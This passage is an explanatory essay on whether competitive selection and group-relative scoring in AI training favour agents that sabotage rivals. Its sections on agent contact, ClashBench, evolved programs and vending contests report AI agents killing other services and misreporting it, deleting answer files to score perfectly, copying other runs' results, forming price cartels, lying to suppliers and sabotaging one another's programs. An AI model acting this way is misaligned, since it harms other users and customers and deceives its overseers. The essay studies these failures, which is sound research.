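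The program used Elo ratings, the chess rating system, to estimate each agent's chance of beating another. At intervals it compared two agents and, if one was clearly weaker, replaced it with a copy of the stronger one. The paper gives the threshold as a win probability below 70%. The intended rule was presumably that the stronger agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning, since otherwise agents would often copy weaker rivals.

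Both the score and the ranking are relative here. An agent that raises its team's chance of winning by five percentage points does the same for its teammate and lowers each of its two opponents' chances by five points, so the changes add up to zero, as they did for the fighting cows. Teammates are also rivals, since the program may later replace one with a copy of the other. But they win or lose together, so an agent that hinders its teammate also lowers its own rating.

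Hindering opponents is the task in a competitive game, so a population that gets better at it isn't misbehaving. The designer decides which ways of hindering are allowed. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents at simulated soccer, drawing four at random for each two-a-side match. An agent became eligible for replacement when its expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%. The researchers disabled physical contact between players, so agents couldn't foul each other and could prevent goals only by playing the ball.

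When agents are scored on winning, each agent's score depends on who else is in the population. Liu and colleagues had three teams in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where A usually avoided losing to B, B to C, and C to A. Adding more copies of B would have raised A's rating without any change in A. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows that designers can also choose who trains against whom. Every agent can train against every other, or each against its own past versions. One agent can even learn to beat another that never trains against it.

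In the best-known league of this kind, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues spent 44 days training 12 agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Three were main agents, and the other nine were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. At intervals each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which eventually held almost 900 players. A main agent's opponents included itself and its earlier versions. The agents improved by learning from their matches rather than by replacing one another, and losing a match did not harm a frozen copy.

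In a mixed-motive setting, candidates share some interests and compete over others. Suppose a developer wants agents that gather food efficiently and puts eight of them in one field. Each agent's score is the amount it gathers, which is an absolute measure, and the developer copies the two best. An agent can get ahead by gathering faster, as the developer intends, or by blocking its neighbours, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The same questions apply as with the quail about how closely related the agents are and whether the developer compares them within a field or across many. Blocking is an unwanted shortcut here, whereas tagging an opponent in Capture the Flag is part of the game.

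### Scores relative to a group of attempts

Developers often train language models with a score that is explicitly relative. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a reward, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one. The group mean measures how hard the task is, so a success changes the model more when every other attempt at the task failed than when nearly all of them succeeded.

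If two of four attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +1.73. A successful attempt would get a larger advantage if it could make the other one fail. But attempts that run in isolation can't affect each other, so each can beat the group mean only by earning more reward. Relative scoring is harmless in this case, as it is in population-based training of separate models.

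This would change if attempts could affect one another. Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's score by c points and the score of every other attempt in the group by b points. If k attempts attack, each attacker loses c + (k − 1)b points and each of the others loses kb. An attacker therefore ends up b − c points ahead of a non-attacker, however many attempts attack, and training would reinforce attacking whenever b is greater than c. If each attack hits only one other attempt, chosen at random, the average harm to each of the others is the damage divided by the number of other attempts. Training would then reinforce an attack that takes 1 point from the attacker and 10 from its target in a group of eight but not in a group of 16, because the threshold is again a group size of 11.

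Dividing by the standard deviation can make the problem worse. If one of eight attempts attacks the others, and those seven earn equal rewards, its advantage is √7 (about 2.6) whether its reward is higher by half a point or by a hundredth of a point. Training therefore reinforces an attack that yields a small gain as strongly as one that yields a large gain.

Coming from the same model doesn't protect the attempts from one another. Relatedness protects group mates only when selection compares individuals from different groups, and group-relative training compares attempts only within a group, as Goodnight did with his cress plants. The attempts in a group differ in what they happened to do, and those that attacked would score higher than those that didn't, even if every attempt would have earned more in a group without attacks.

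### Accidental contact

Whether attempts are isolated depends on the computers as well as the algorithm. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes a system that runs hundreds of attempts at once on shared hardware. To save memory, the attempts share one physical copy of whatever they have in common. Each attempt gets its own copy of any part it changes, so this sharing doesn't let it alter another's data.

Ordinary files are riskier. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), which trains agents to edit workbooks, warns that if two attempts used the same file, one could overwrite the other's edits or corrupt the version that determines its reward. It gives each attempt a separate folder to prevent this. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested the scoring code of a software benchmark and found that one attempt could overwrite another's results because both used the same workspace. The researchers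 triggered the overwrite themselves, so the test doesn't show that an agent would do it.

There are also cases in which agents made contact on their own:

- In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), some agents went looking for the solutions of other agents running in parallel. Searches of a database of past sessions turned up in 72 of about 43,000 records. Other agents tried to open rivals' solution files, which the system refused, though all the agents could use one temporary folder. Excluding every run with possible contact did not change the main results.
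- In early tests for *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that couldn't generate the data it needed found folders from five previous runs and copied their results. Another tried to clean up its workspace by shutting down every Python process on the system, including its own.
- *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports two agents on the same project that each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests.

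Reading a rival's answer doesn't change the rival's score, though it can lower the rival's rank. The deleted folder is closer to real harm, but those agents were working on the same job and seem to have just picked the same name.

Candidates can also affect one another by sharing hardware. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the machines on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents. Some agents crashed the core of the operating system or filled tens of gigabytes of storage with ordinary commands, and failures like these can disrupt other tasks on the same hardware. Tasks also slow each other down when they run normally. Sharing processor cores delayed time-sensitive tasks by 45%, which stricter scheduling reduced to 17%. If a developer scores programs on their speed, a candidate's score falls when other tasks on the same machine are busy, even if those tasks are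 working as intended.

Agents may also take resources on purpose. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 language models tasks that needed something another program was already using, such as disk space, a network port or graphics processor memory. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the other program failed. In one run, an agent asked to start a training job shut down a working service to free the processor, then reported only that training was under way. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made this behavior less common but didn't stop it.

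The researchers built every case around a conflict and gave the agents enough authority to disrupt the other program, so the 44.5% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The agents, which weren't competing for a rank, disrupted other programs because those programs were in the way, much as a quail eats food that its cage mates need. In a training run where the attempts shared a machine, though, the same behaviour would lower a rival's reward, and a group-relative score would then reinforce it. None of the cases above shows an agent damaging a rival's work to outrank it.

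Candidates that never share a machine can still affect one another through a judge. If a language model reads several answers together and ranks them, one answer can affect how the judge sees the rest, for instance by claiming that a rival method contains an error. Such a claim might help readers if it is true, but the answer making it might win even if the claim is false. Having the judge read one answer at a time prevents this. Novikov and colleagues' AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model grade programs for qualities such as simplicity, and it adds these grades to each program's own scores.

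### Selection between models and learning within them

Copying a neural network also copies what it learned, because the copy has all the weights that training produced. Hens, by contrast, don't pass on learned pecking through their genes. If one agent in a population discovers that blocking its neighbours works, a single round of copying can give several others the same skill.

Population-based training combines selection with learning. Between rounds of copying, each model learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in small steps towards whatever earned more reward. An agent can learn to harm others this way without any selection. If it gets more food when it blocks a neighbour, it will block more often, even if it is the only agent in training. Learning is also faster than selection because it can use thousands of the agent's own actions, whereas selection can only choose among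 differences that already exist between candidates.

Learning and selection sometimes favour opposite behaviour. An agent that learns from its own total reward is like the person who won't pay $1 to cost a colleague $10. It stops making attacks that lower that reward, even when selection in a small population would favour them. The group-relative advantage removes this difference because the agent learns from how its reward compares with its rivals'. The difference would remain if the baseline were something the other attempts couldn't influence, such as the model's average reward in earlier rounds.

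Selection can also change which rewards agents learn to maximise. The Capture the Flag agents learned nothing when their only reward was the result of the match, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 kinds of game event. Each agent learned to maximise its own rewards, while selection copied and altered the tables of agents that won. If rewarding an agent for thwarting opponents had led to more wins, selection could have spread that reward, and every agent that inherited it would have learned to seek it. This is one way training could produce the spiteful preferences that worry Macé and colleagues, though a strong internal reward during training doesn't prove that the finished agent wants anything.

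A researcher can test whether learning alone produces a harmful habit by repeating the training with copying switched off. If the habit appears only with copying, selection contributed, either by spreading the habit or by changing the rewards.

### The methods compared

"Relative" in the table covers both scores that depend on rivals and absolute scores that the program turns into ranks.

| Method | Do candidates meet? | Is the score relative? | Are group mates copies? |
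|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training of separate models | No | Absolute score, then ranked | Some share a recent ancestor, but they never interact |
| Evolution strategies | Not usually | Often ranked | Near-copies, with relatedness of about 0 |
| Tournament selection with separate tests | No | Absolute score, then ranked | Drawn at random from the population |
| AlphaEvolve and similar program searches | Only as text in prompts | Usually an absolute score, then ranked | Programs on an island often share ancestors |
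| Program search with coding agents | Through any shared files, database or hardware | Usually an absolute score, then ranked | One model may write them all, but the programs differ |
| Capture the Flag and simulated soccer | Yes, as teammates and opponents | Yes, by wins | Separate learners, some recently copied from others |
| StarCraft league | Yes, as opponents | Yes, by wins | Main agents also face themselves and their past versions |
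| Mixed-motive environments | Yes | The designer decides | The designer decides |
| Group-relative training of language models | Not if attempts are isolated | Yes, against the group mean | Yes, but training compares them within the group |

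## Have evolved robots and programs harmed their rivals?

Unlike hen breeders, researchers working with simulated robots can switch off one way the candidates affect one another and then rerun the whole breeding programme. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) did this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Their robots searched for food and carried blue lights that the other robots could see.

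### Lights on and lights off

Groups of ten robots spent a minute at a time in an arena three metres square. Food and poison lay near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place.

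A small neural network steered each robot and controlled its light, which carried no penalty for use. The networks started out random, and selection acted on the strengths of their connections. Each population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten and evolved for 500 generations. The groups consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. The researchers bred either from the 200 robots with the highest scores, whatever group they came from, or from all the robots in the 20 best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times with working lights and compared the results with populations whose lights they had disabled. Real robots behaved the same way when the researchers gave them the evolved networks.

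*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) reports gains of 7.1% to 16.7% in the three treatments that benefited from the lights.

| Groups and selection | Score with lights off | Effect of working lights |
|---|---|---|
| Clones, group selection | Highest | Gain |
| Clones, individual selection | Intermediate | Gain |
| Strangers, individual selection | Intermediate | 4.7% loss |
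| Strangers, group selection | Lowest | Gain |

Clones under group selection evolved two kinds of signal. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots shone near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight, they shone near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The populations that signalled food scored about 32% higher, but none of the other eight switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have made the robots respond wrongly to each other's signals.

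In all 20 populations where robots were grouped with strangers and selected individually, they tended to light up when they were far from the food. This behavior probably spread because fewer robots at the food meant less pushing, which helped the robots that lit up. In a population of 1,000, hindering nine group mates would by itself have given a robot little advantage.

With the lights off, the robots could still push one another, but they had lost their main way of influencing each other. That left little harm for group selection to prevent, and strangers under group selection did worst of all, because good robots in poor groups left no offspring while poor robots in good groups did. If robots don't affect one another at all, the averages of groups of ten strangers vary only 1/√10 as much as individual scores, so keeping the best fifth of groups improves the robots only about 32% as fast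 as keeping the best fifth of individuals.

### Keeping the food dark

In 17 of the 20 populations of strangers, robots still drove towards blue light, even though their group mates tended to shine it away from the food. To find out why, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the same treatment generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*.

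At first the robots shone their blue lights at random, about half the time. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, the blue light became strongest near the food, and robots that followed it did better. When the researchers forced separate populations to keep shining at random, the attraction to blue light appeared within ten generations and lasted.

To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided a robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They then worked out the share of the time, *w*, that the food lay in the quarter of each rank. The index of information is

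1 − H / log 4, where H = −(the sum of *w* × log *w* over the four ranks).

H measures uncertainty about where the food is. The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters and 1 if it is always in the quarter of the same rank.

When the robots could control their lights, the index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would have that value if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%. The index then fell sharply until about generation 46, as robots stopped shining their lights near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone their lights there, though 11.2% shone them there more than half the time.

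The index never reached zero, because selection for concealment weakened as the robots' light revealed less about where the food was. Robots then responded less to the light, so a robot that shone near the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. Mutation kept producing such robots. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots shone near the food a third less often. But more of them also reached the food and stayed there, so the light revealed about as much as before.

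*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes another form of concealment. Some competing robots still lit up when they found food, but then drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them.

The 2007 paper called the strangers' signals deceptive, as did National Geographic's headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. In the thesis, Mitri replaced "deceptive signaling" with "communication that decreases performance of receivers". The later wording fits better, because the main change was that robots stopped shining near the food. This harm resembles a quail eating more than its share. A dark robot would benefit from having the food to itself even if its rivals found another meal elsewhere. A designer who wanted the whole group to feed well would still not want robots to conceal the food.

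Concealment also doesn't explain all of the 4.7% loss. Mitri traced the loss to the 2.3% of robots that were either strongly attracted to blue light or strongly avoided it. These robots scored close to zero, while the other robots' scores didn't differ significantly from the best. But 2.3% of robots scoring almost nothing would lower the average by only about 2.2%, which is less than half of the loss. Bad mutations may also have caused some of their failures. With the lights disabled, a faulty response to blue light does no damage, so working lights could lower scores a little even if no robot misled another.

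### The same selection with more relatives

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) always selected individuals and changed only how closely related group mates were. They put the robots in groups of eight and bred from the best 160 of 800. They mixed clones with unrelated robots to get five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, and ran 30 populations at each level. At a relatedness of 0.75, for example, a group had seven clones and one other robot.

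Higher relatedness correlated with more reliable signals (0.58) and better scores (0.64). Scores rose significantly between a relatedness of 0 and 0.75 and then levelled off. Robots in more closely related groups shone more often near the food and less often near the poison. This fits the quail estimates, in which harm also shrank among relatives.

To check that the lights were responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with robots that couldn't see blue. Relatedness then had no significant effect on scores. Among unrelated robots, those that could see blue light scored lower than those that couldn't, which supports the 2007 result with a different kind of control. Mitri and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the suppression of information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because robots that can't see the light get no information from it either. The robots that could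 see it must also have responded to it in ways that hurt them.

How often the robots used their lights had no significant correlation with relatedness, so the researchers would have learned little by counting it. Populations that used their lights more had lower scores when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and higher scores when they were clones (0.88).

### When robots stop helping

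Individual selection can also remove helpful behaviour. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved teams of ten small simulated robots that pushed tokens to one side of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots. A robot earned one point for delivering a small token, while every member of the team earned one point when a large token was delivered, including those that hadn't helped.

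The researchers tested clones and strangers under both individual and team selection, as in the experiment with lights. They ran each combination 20 times for 300 generations in three versions of the task.

| Tokens in the arena | Highest team scores | Lowest team scores |
|---|---|---|
| Six small | Strangers, individual selection | Strangers, team selection |
| Four large | Clones, either kind of selection | Strangers, either kind of selection |
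| Six small and four large | Clones, either kind of selection | Strangers, either kind of selection |

Strangers succeeded with small tokens because more of their networks were tested. A population of 100 teams contained 1,000 different networks if teammates were strangers, but only 100 if they were clones. When Waibel and colleagues equalized the testing, strangers under individual selection did no better than clones, and strangers under team selection still did worst. The experiment with lights had the same imbalance, so its comparisons between clones and strangers are less reliable than its comparisons of the same kind of group with and without lights.

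When the arena held both small and large tokens, strangers under individual selection collected most of the small ones and very few of the large ones. Strangers under team selection still cooperated on the large ones, but their total scores were no better, presumably because team selection was poor at identifying good robots.

Waibel and colleagues then tested whether the way they awarded points had caused the neglect of large tokens. They evolved teams of unrelated robots under individual selection, giving five points to each of the two robots that delivered a large token and nothing to the rest. By generation 300, the robots were collecting a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then went back to giving one point to each of the ten team members. A large token was still worth ten points in total, but by generation 500 the robots had largely abandoned large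 tokens for small ones, and team scores had fallen.

Under the shared reward, a robot earned one point for delivering either kind of token, but it had to find a partner to move a large one. The nine points that went to its teammates didn't help it get selected. The average score therefore fell even though no robot attacked another, so a falling average doesn't prove that selection has bred saboteurs.

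### A move that crashed the other player

One anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected is much closer to sabotage. In 1997, students in a graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one used an evolved neural network. The way it encoded moves let it choose squares extremely far away.

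Evolution produced programs that won many games by opening with a move to a distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their model of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move worked only because it stopped the opponent from playing, and did nothing to build a row of five.

This was unwanted sabotage, since the task was to play the game well. The programs that crashed were other students' entries, which were not competing to be copied within the evolving population. Harming them still raised a program's score because the score counted wins. A developer who tests agents against a fixed outside opponent can have the same problem if the agents can win by breaking that opponent.

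In another anecdote, researchers were evolving repairs to a faulty program. The candidates were supposed to be separate, and the researchers scored each one by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. Programs that were clearly still broken suddenly began getting perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and all its peers.

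The deletion was unwanted, but it raised the rivals' scores, so the program that did it gained no advantage over the others that also received full marks. A program that damaged only its rivals' results would have risen in the ranking.

These anecdotes show what can happen, but not how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the evolutionary runs that produced no surprise. The robot experiments are better evidence on frequency because the researchers reported every population, but the figures apply only to those arenas and scoring rules.

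### Core War, where harm is the task

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the goal is to shut down opposing programs and be the last one running. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a simulated memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns carrying out one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold another warrior's code. A common attack is to plant an instruction that shuts down any process that runs it. Some warriors scatter these instructions through memory, while others search for an enemy first or make many copies of themselves.

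Researchers have bred warriors since at least 1991, mostly with genetic programming. Some became top performers in a miniature version of the game, but most of these methods worked only in small memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and alter warriors for the full-sized game.

Their scoring rule directly rewards eliminating rivals. In a battle among N warriors, it spreads N points evenly over the battle, and the warriors still alive at each moment split that moment's share. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one destroys the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its victim scores 0.5. The total stays the same as long as at least one warrior survives, so one warrior's gain is another's loss, as in the cow fights.

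In each round, the system searched for a new warrior that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. The candidates fought those champions rather than one another. The search grouped the candidates by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best in each group. Destroying an old champion raised a candidate's score without lowering the score of any other candidate for the same place. The warriors therefore evolved to harm their opponents, but they could not sabotage the programs they competed with for selection.

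Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of them on average. After evolution, 89.1% of the human-written warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and each could beat or tie only 27.9% of the human-written ones on average.

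Across 96 runs, warriors from later rounds beat or tied a growing share of human-written opponents they had never met, and one beat about 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, although their code remained just as varied. The most successful types usually started many processes, so an opponent had to stop all of them to win. A warrior scores by staying alive as well as by killing, so much of what evolved may have been resistance to attack.

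Some warriors also exploited flaws in the simulator, for example by making numbers grow astronomically large, and Kumar and colleagues changed the code to prevent this. These exploits were outside the assigned task, even in a game that rewards destruction, but Kumar and colleagues don't report that they damaged opponents.

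## What do learning agents and language models do when they compete?

Agents can learn to harm a rival even if nobody copies the winners. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to gather apples in a small simulated world. An agent earned a point for each apple, and apples grew back after a delay that the researchers could set. Each agent could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while but earned the shooter no points.

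The agents learned by trial and error. Each agent used a neural network to estimate how much reward an action would eventually bring, and increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. After 40 million steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer.

To see why, suppose two agents share a field that grows one apple every five steps, so each gets about 0.1 apples a step. If one shoots the other and removes it for 25 steps, the shooter gets about 2.5 extra apples, minus any it could have picked while aiming. If apples grow faster than one agent can pick them, the shooter gains nothing. With five agents, removing one gets the shooter only 0.25 extra apples, and each of the three bystanders gains the same amount.

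Firing the beam is sabotage, because it would be pointless if it didn't hurt the rival. Each agent learned to do this only from the reward it got for collecting apples. Leibo and colleagues didn't copy successful agents or discard weak ones.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, since the extra apples come some time after the shot. Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues explained by saying that aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves got more reward for catching their prey together, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Hunting together was the harder skill, so larger networks seem to have helped agents learn whatever complicated behaviour was rewarded.

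Firing the beam took time but did not lower the shooter's score. In a related game, Cleanup, the shooter loses one point and the target loses 50, according to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write programs to play both games. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to fire unless removing the target gets it more than one extra apple. But if a developer copied agents in proportion to their scores, the target's 50-point loss alone would make firing at a random rival worthwhile in any population of fewer than 51 agents.

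### When reward teaches cooperation

Reward can also teach agents to cooperate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) had agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned 0. Agents paired at random learned to defect.

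The researchers then let agents choose their partners after seeing everyone's last move. By about 2,500 episodes, agents were learning to pick cooperators and exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell as more agents learned to retaliate, and after about 15,000 the agents mostly cooperated. Many had learned tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move). Agents were still maximising their own reward, but others chose cooperators more often, which gave cooperators more chances to earn points.

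Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put agents on a grid and let each refuse to play with any of its four neighbours. The agents learned to avoid defectors, and cooperators ended up in clusters. The learning agents cooperated more and earned more than agents in a standard model that copied successful neighbours, a process close to selection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the learners also had the option of refusing to play.

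In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) combined learning with selection. Their agents chose whether to pay into a common pot that everyone shared, and agents with higher average payoffs left more offspring. Depending on how the pot paid out, selection favoured high, low or intermediate levels of exploration, which is how often agents tried actions that didn't look best. Agents could withhold money but couldn't attack, so the experiment shows that selection changed how agents learn, but not that it bred agents that harm their competitors.

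### Copying the best-scoring language models

With language models, experimenters can pass text from one generation to the next without changing the weights. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, did this with groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource and wrote a one-sentence strategy for itself. In each of 12 rounds, the agents were paired, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other. The recipient got twice the amount given. The donor could see what the recipient had recently given to another agent.

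After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own versions. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times per model.

Selection seems to favour stingy agents here. Each gift takes one unit from the donor and gives the recipient two, so a generous population gains units overall, but an agent that keeps its units finishes ahead of one that gives them away. Generosity can help an agent survive only if others repay it.

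The results depended on the model. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, resources declined in all five, though the absolute change was tiny. Results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved and then collapsed. How much agents gave at the start may also matter. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

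Selection may not explain much of this. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run and in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude populations could therefore have become more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

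A control group without selection would help to settle this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one in an experiment where agents inherit system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. The experiment also withholds the market's rules from the agents, so they can't deduce from the rules which behavior is profitable.

In another version of the donation game, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters, and their average resources fell substantially. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%, only a handful of times in all five runs. Claude populations still ended up richer than they had without punishment. The threat may have kept agents generous, or these runs may have been luckier.

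Gemini probably punished others because the prompt gave it a way to hurt them and it used that option too readily, not because selection favored punishment. If survival were proportional to resources, giving up one unit to destroy two of a random rival's would be worthwhile only in a population of two. Keeping the top half makes some well-aimed attacks worthwhile, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini punished in one encounter out of seven.

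### Tournaments between strategies

Other researchers give agents strategies and let the successful ones spread. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) used the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill equally and each can order an expensive dish mostly at the others' expense. After ten rounds, agents could imitate others' strategies. When the language model received no explicit values for punishment, defectors took over by the second iteration. With higher punishment costs, the population shifted to cooperation.

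Of all these experiments, the first result comes closest to showing that selection breeds harm in language-model agents. The harm is the kind a greedy quail does, but the researchers had written the greedy strategy themselves, so selection only spread a behaviour that was already there.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and more successful players replaced less successful ones until only one attitude remained. One example run ended with an entirely aggressive population after 29 iterations, but it had started with eight aggressive players and only two cooperative ones, so the aggressive players could easily have taken over by luck.

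Selection can also act on users' choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who copy which model better performers use and what attitude they ask it to adopt, in games with groups of 4 or 64. When asked to act for the collective, Gemini wrote less cooperative strategies than Claude or GPT in all three games. Users who pass on the same instruction can therefore spread different behaviour if they use different models.

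*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) takes a more mathematical approach to whether deceptive agents outcompete cooperative ones. It starts with equal numbers of three types of agent, all built on the Chinese model Kimi-K2, and calculates how their shares change:

growth rate of a type's share = its expected payoff − the population's average payoff.

This equation assumes a very large population. It can therefore show whether deception spreads by raising the deceiver's own payoff, but it would not capture sabotage that works only when there are few competitors.

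### Rival vending machines

Experiments with deployed models usually involve no selection. The company Andon Labs has language models run simulated vending machine businesses for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each model's score is its final bank balance, not its rank, but the machines compete for the same customers.

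In one round, Futurism reported, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later. The bad advice was sabotage, since it helped Opus only by raising its rivals' costs. The cartel, however, raised the rivals' profits too, by charging customers more. A developer who selected whole groups by their total profit would therefore favour cartels.

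Models have also won without such tactics. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The account comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an obvious interest in the result but was citing Andon Labs.

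Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later contest with a similar outcome. In five Arena runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 finished last. It was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence of a difference between the models. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

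In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. If 300 customers a day always chose the cheapest vending machine and split evenly when prices were equal, keeping the agreement would earn each machine $65 a day. Undercutting it would earn Sol $192 and the others nothing, and would save each customer one cent.

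Vending Times (2026) reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. In the Arena, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Vending Times gave Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but TechFeed identifies that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine without competitors.

A developer who kept only the richest model would have dropped the worst offender in each of the April, June and July contests. But in July the model that broke the fewest agreements came last by a wide margin. The models also differ in skill, so we can't tell from these contests whether cheating makes a model richer. A better test would run the same model with and without permission to make deals.

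No model's weights changed during these contests, and nobody used the winners to produce new models, so the contests show only how models behave when prompted to run a profitable business. Andon Labs suspects that earlier training rewarded such behaviour, which is plausible, but the Arena doesn't test this.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that ordinary models can collude even in a simple market. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched prices to the penny by watching a public list when they didn't.

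### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also set copies of the same model against one another. Three agents each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and only one could succeed. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several Claude models.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They shut down one another's programs, locked rivals out of the system and disguised their own code.

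With Claude Mythos 5, however, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents running Mythos models often locked their rivals out before negotiating, so greater ability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a speed contest between the three languages and the losers gave way, though one agent had looked for a measure that would favour its own language.

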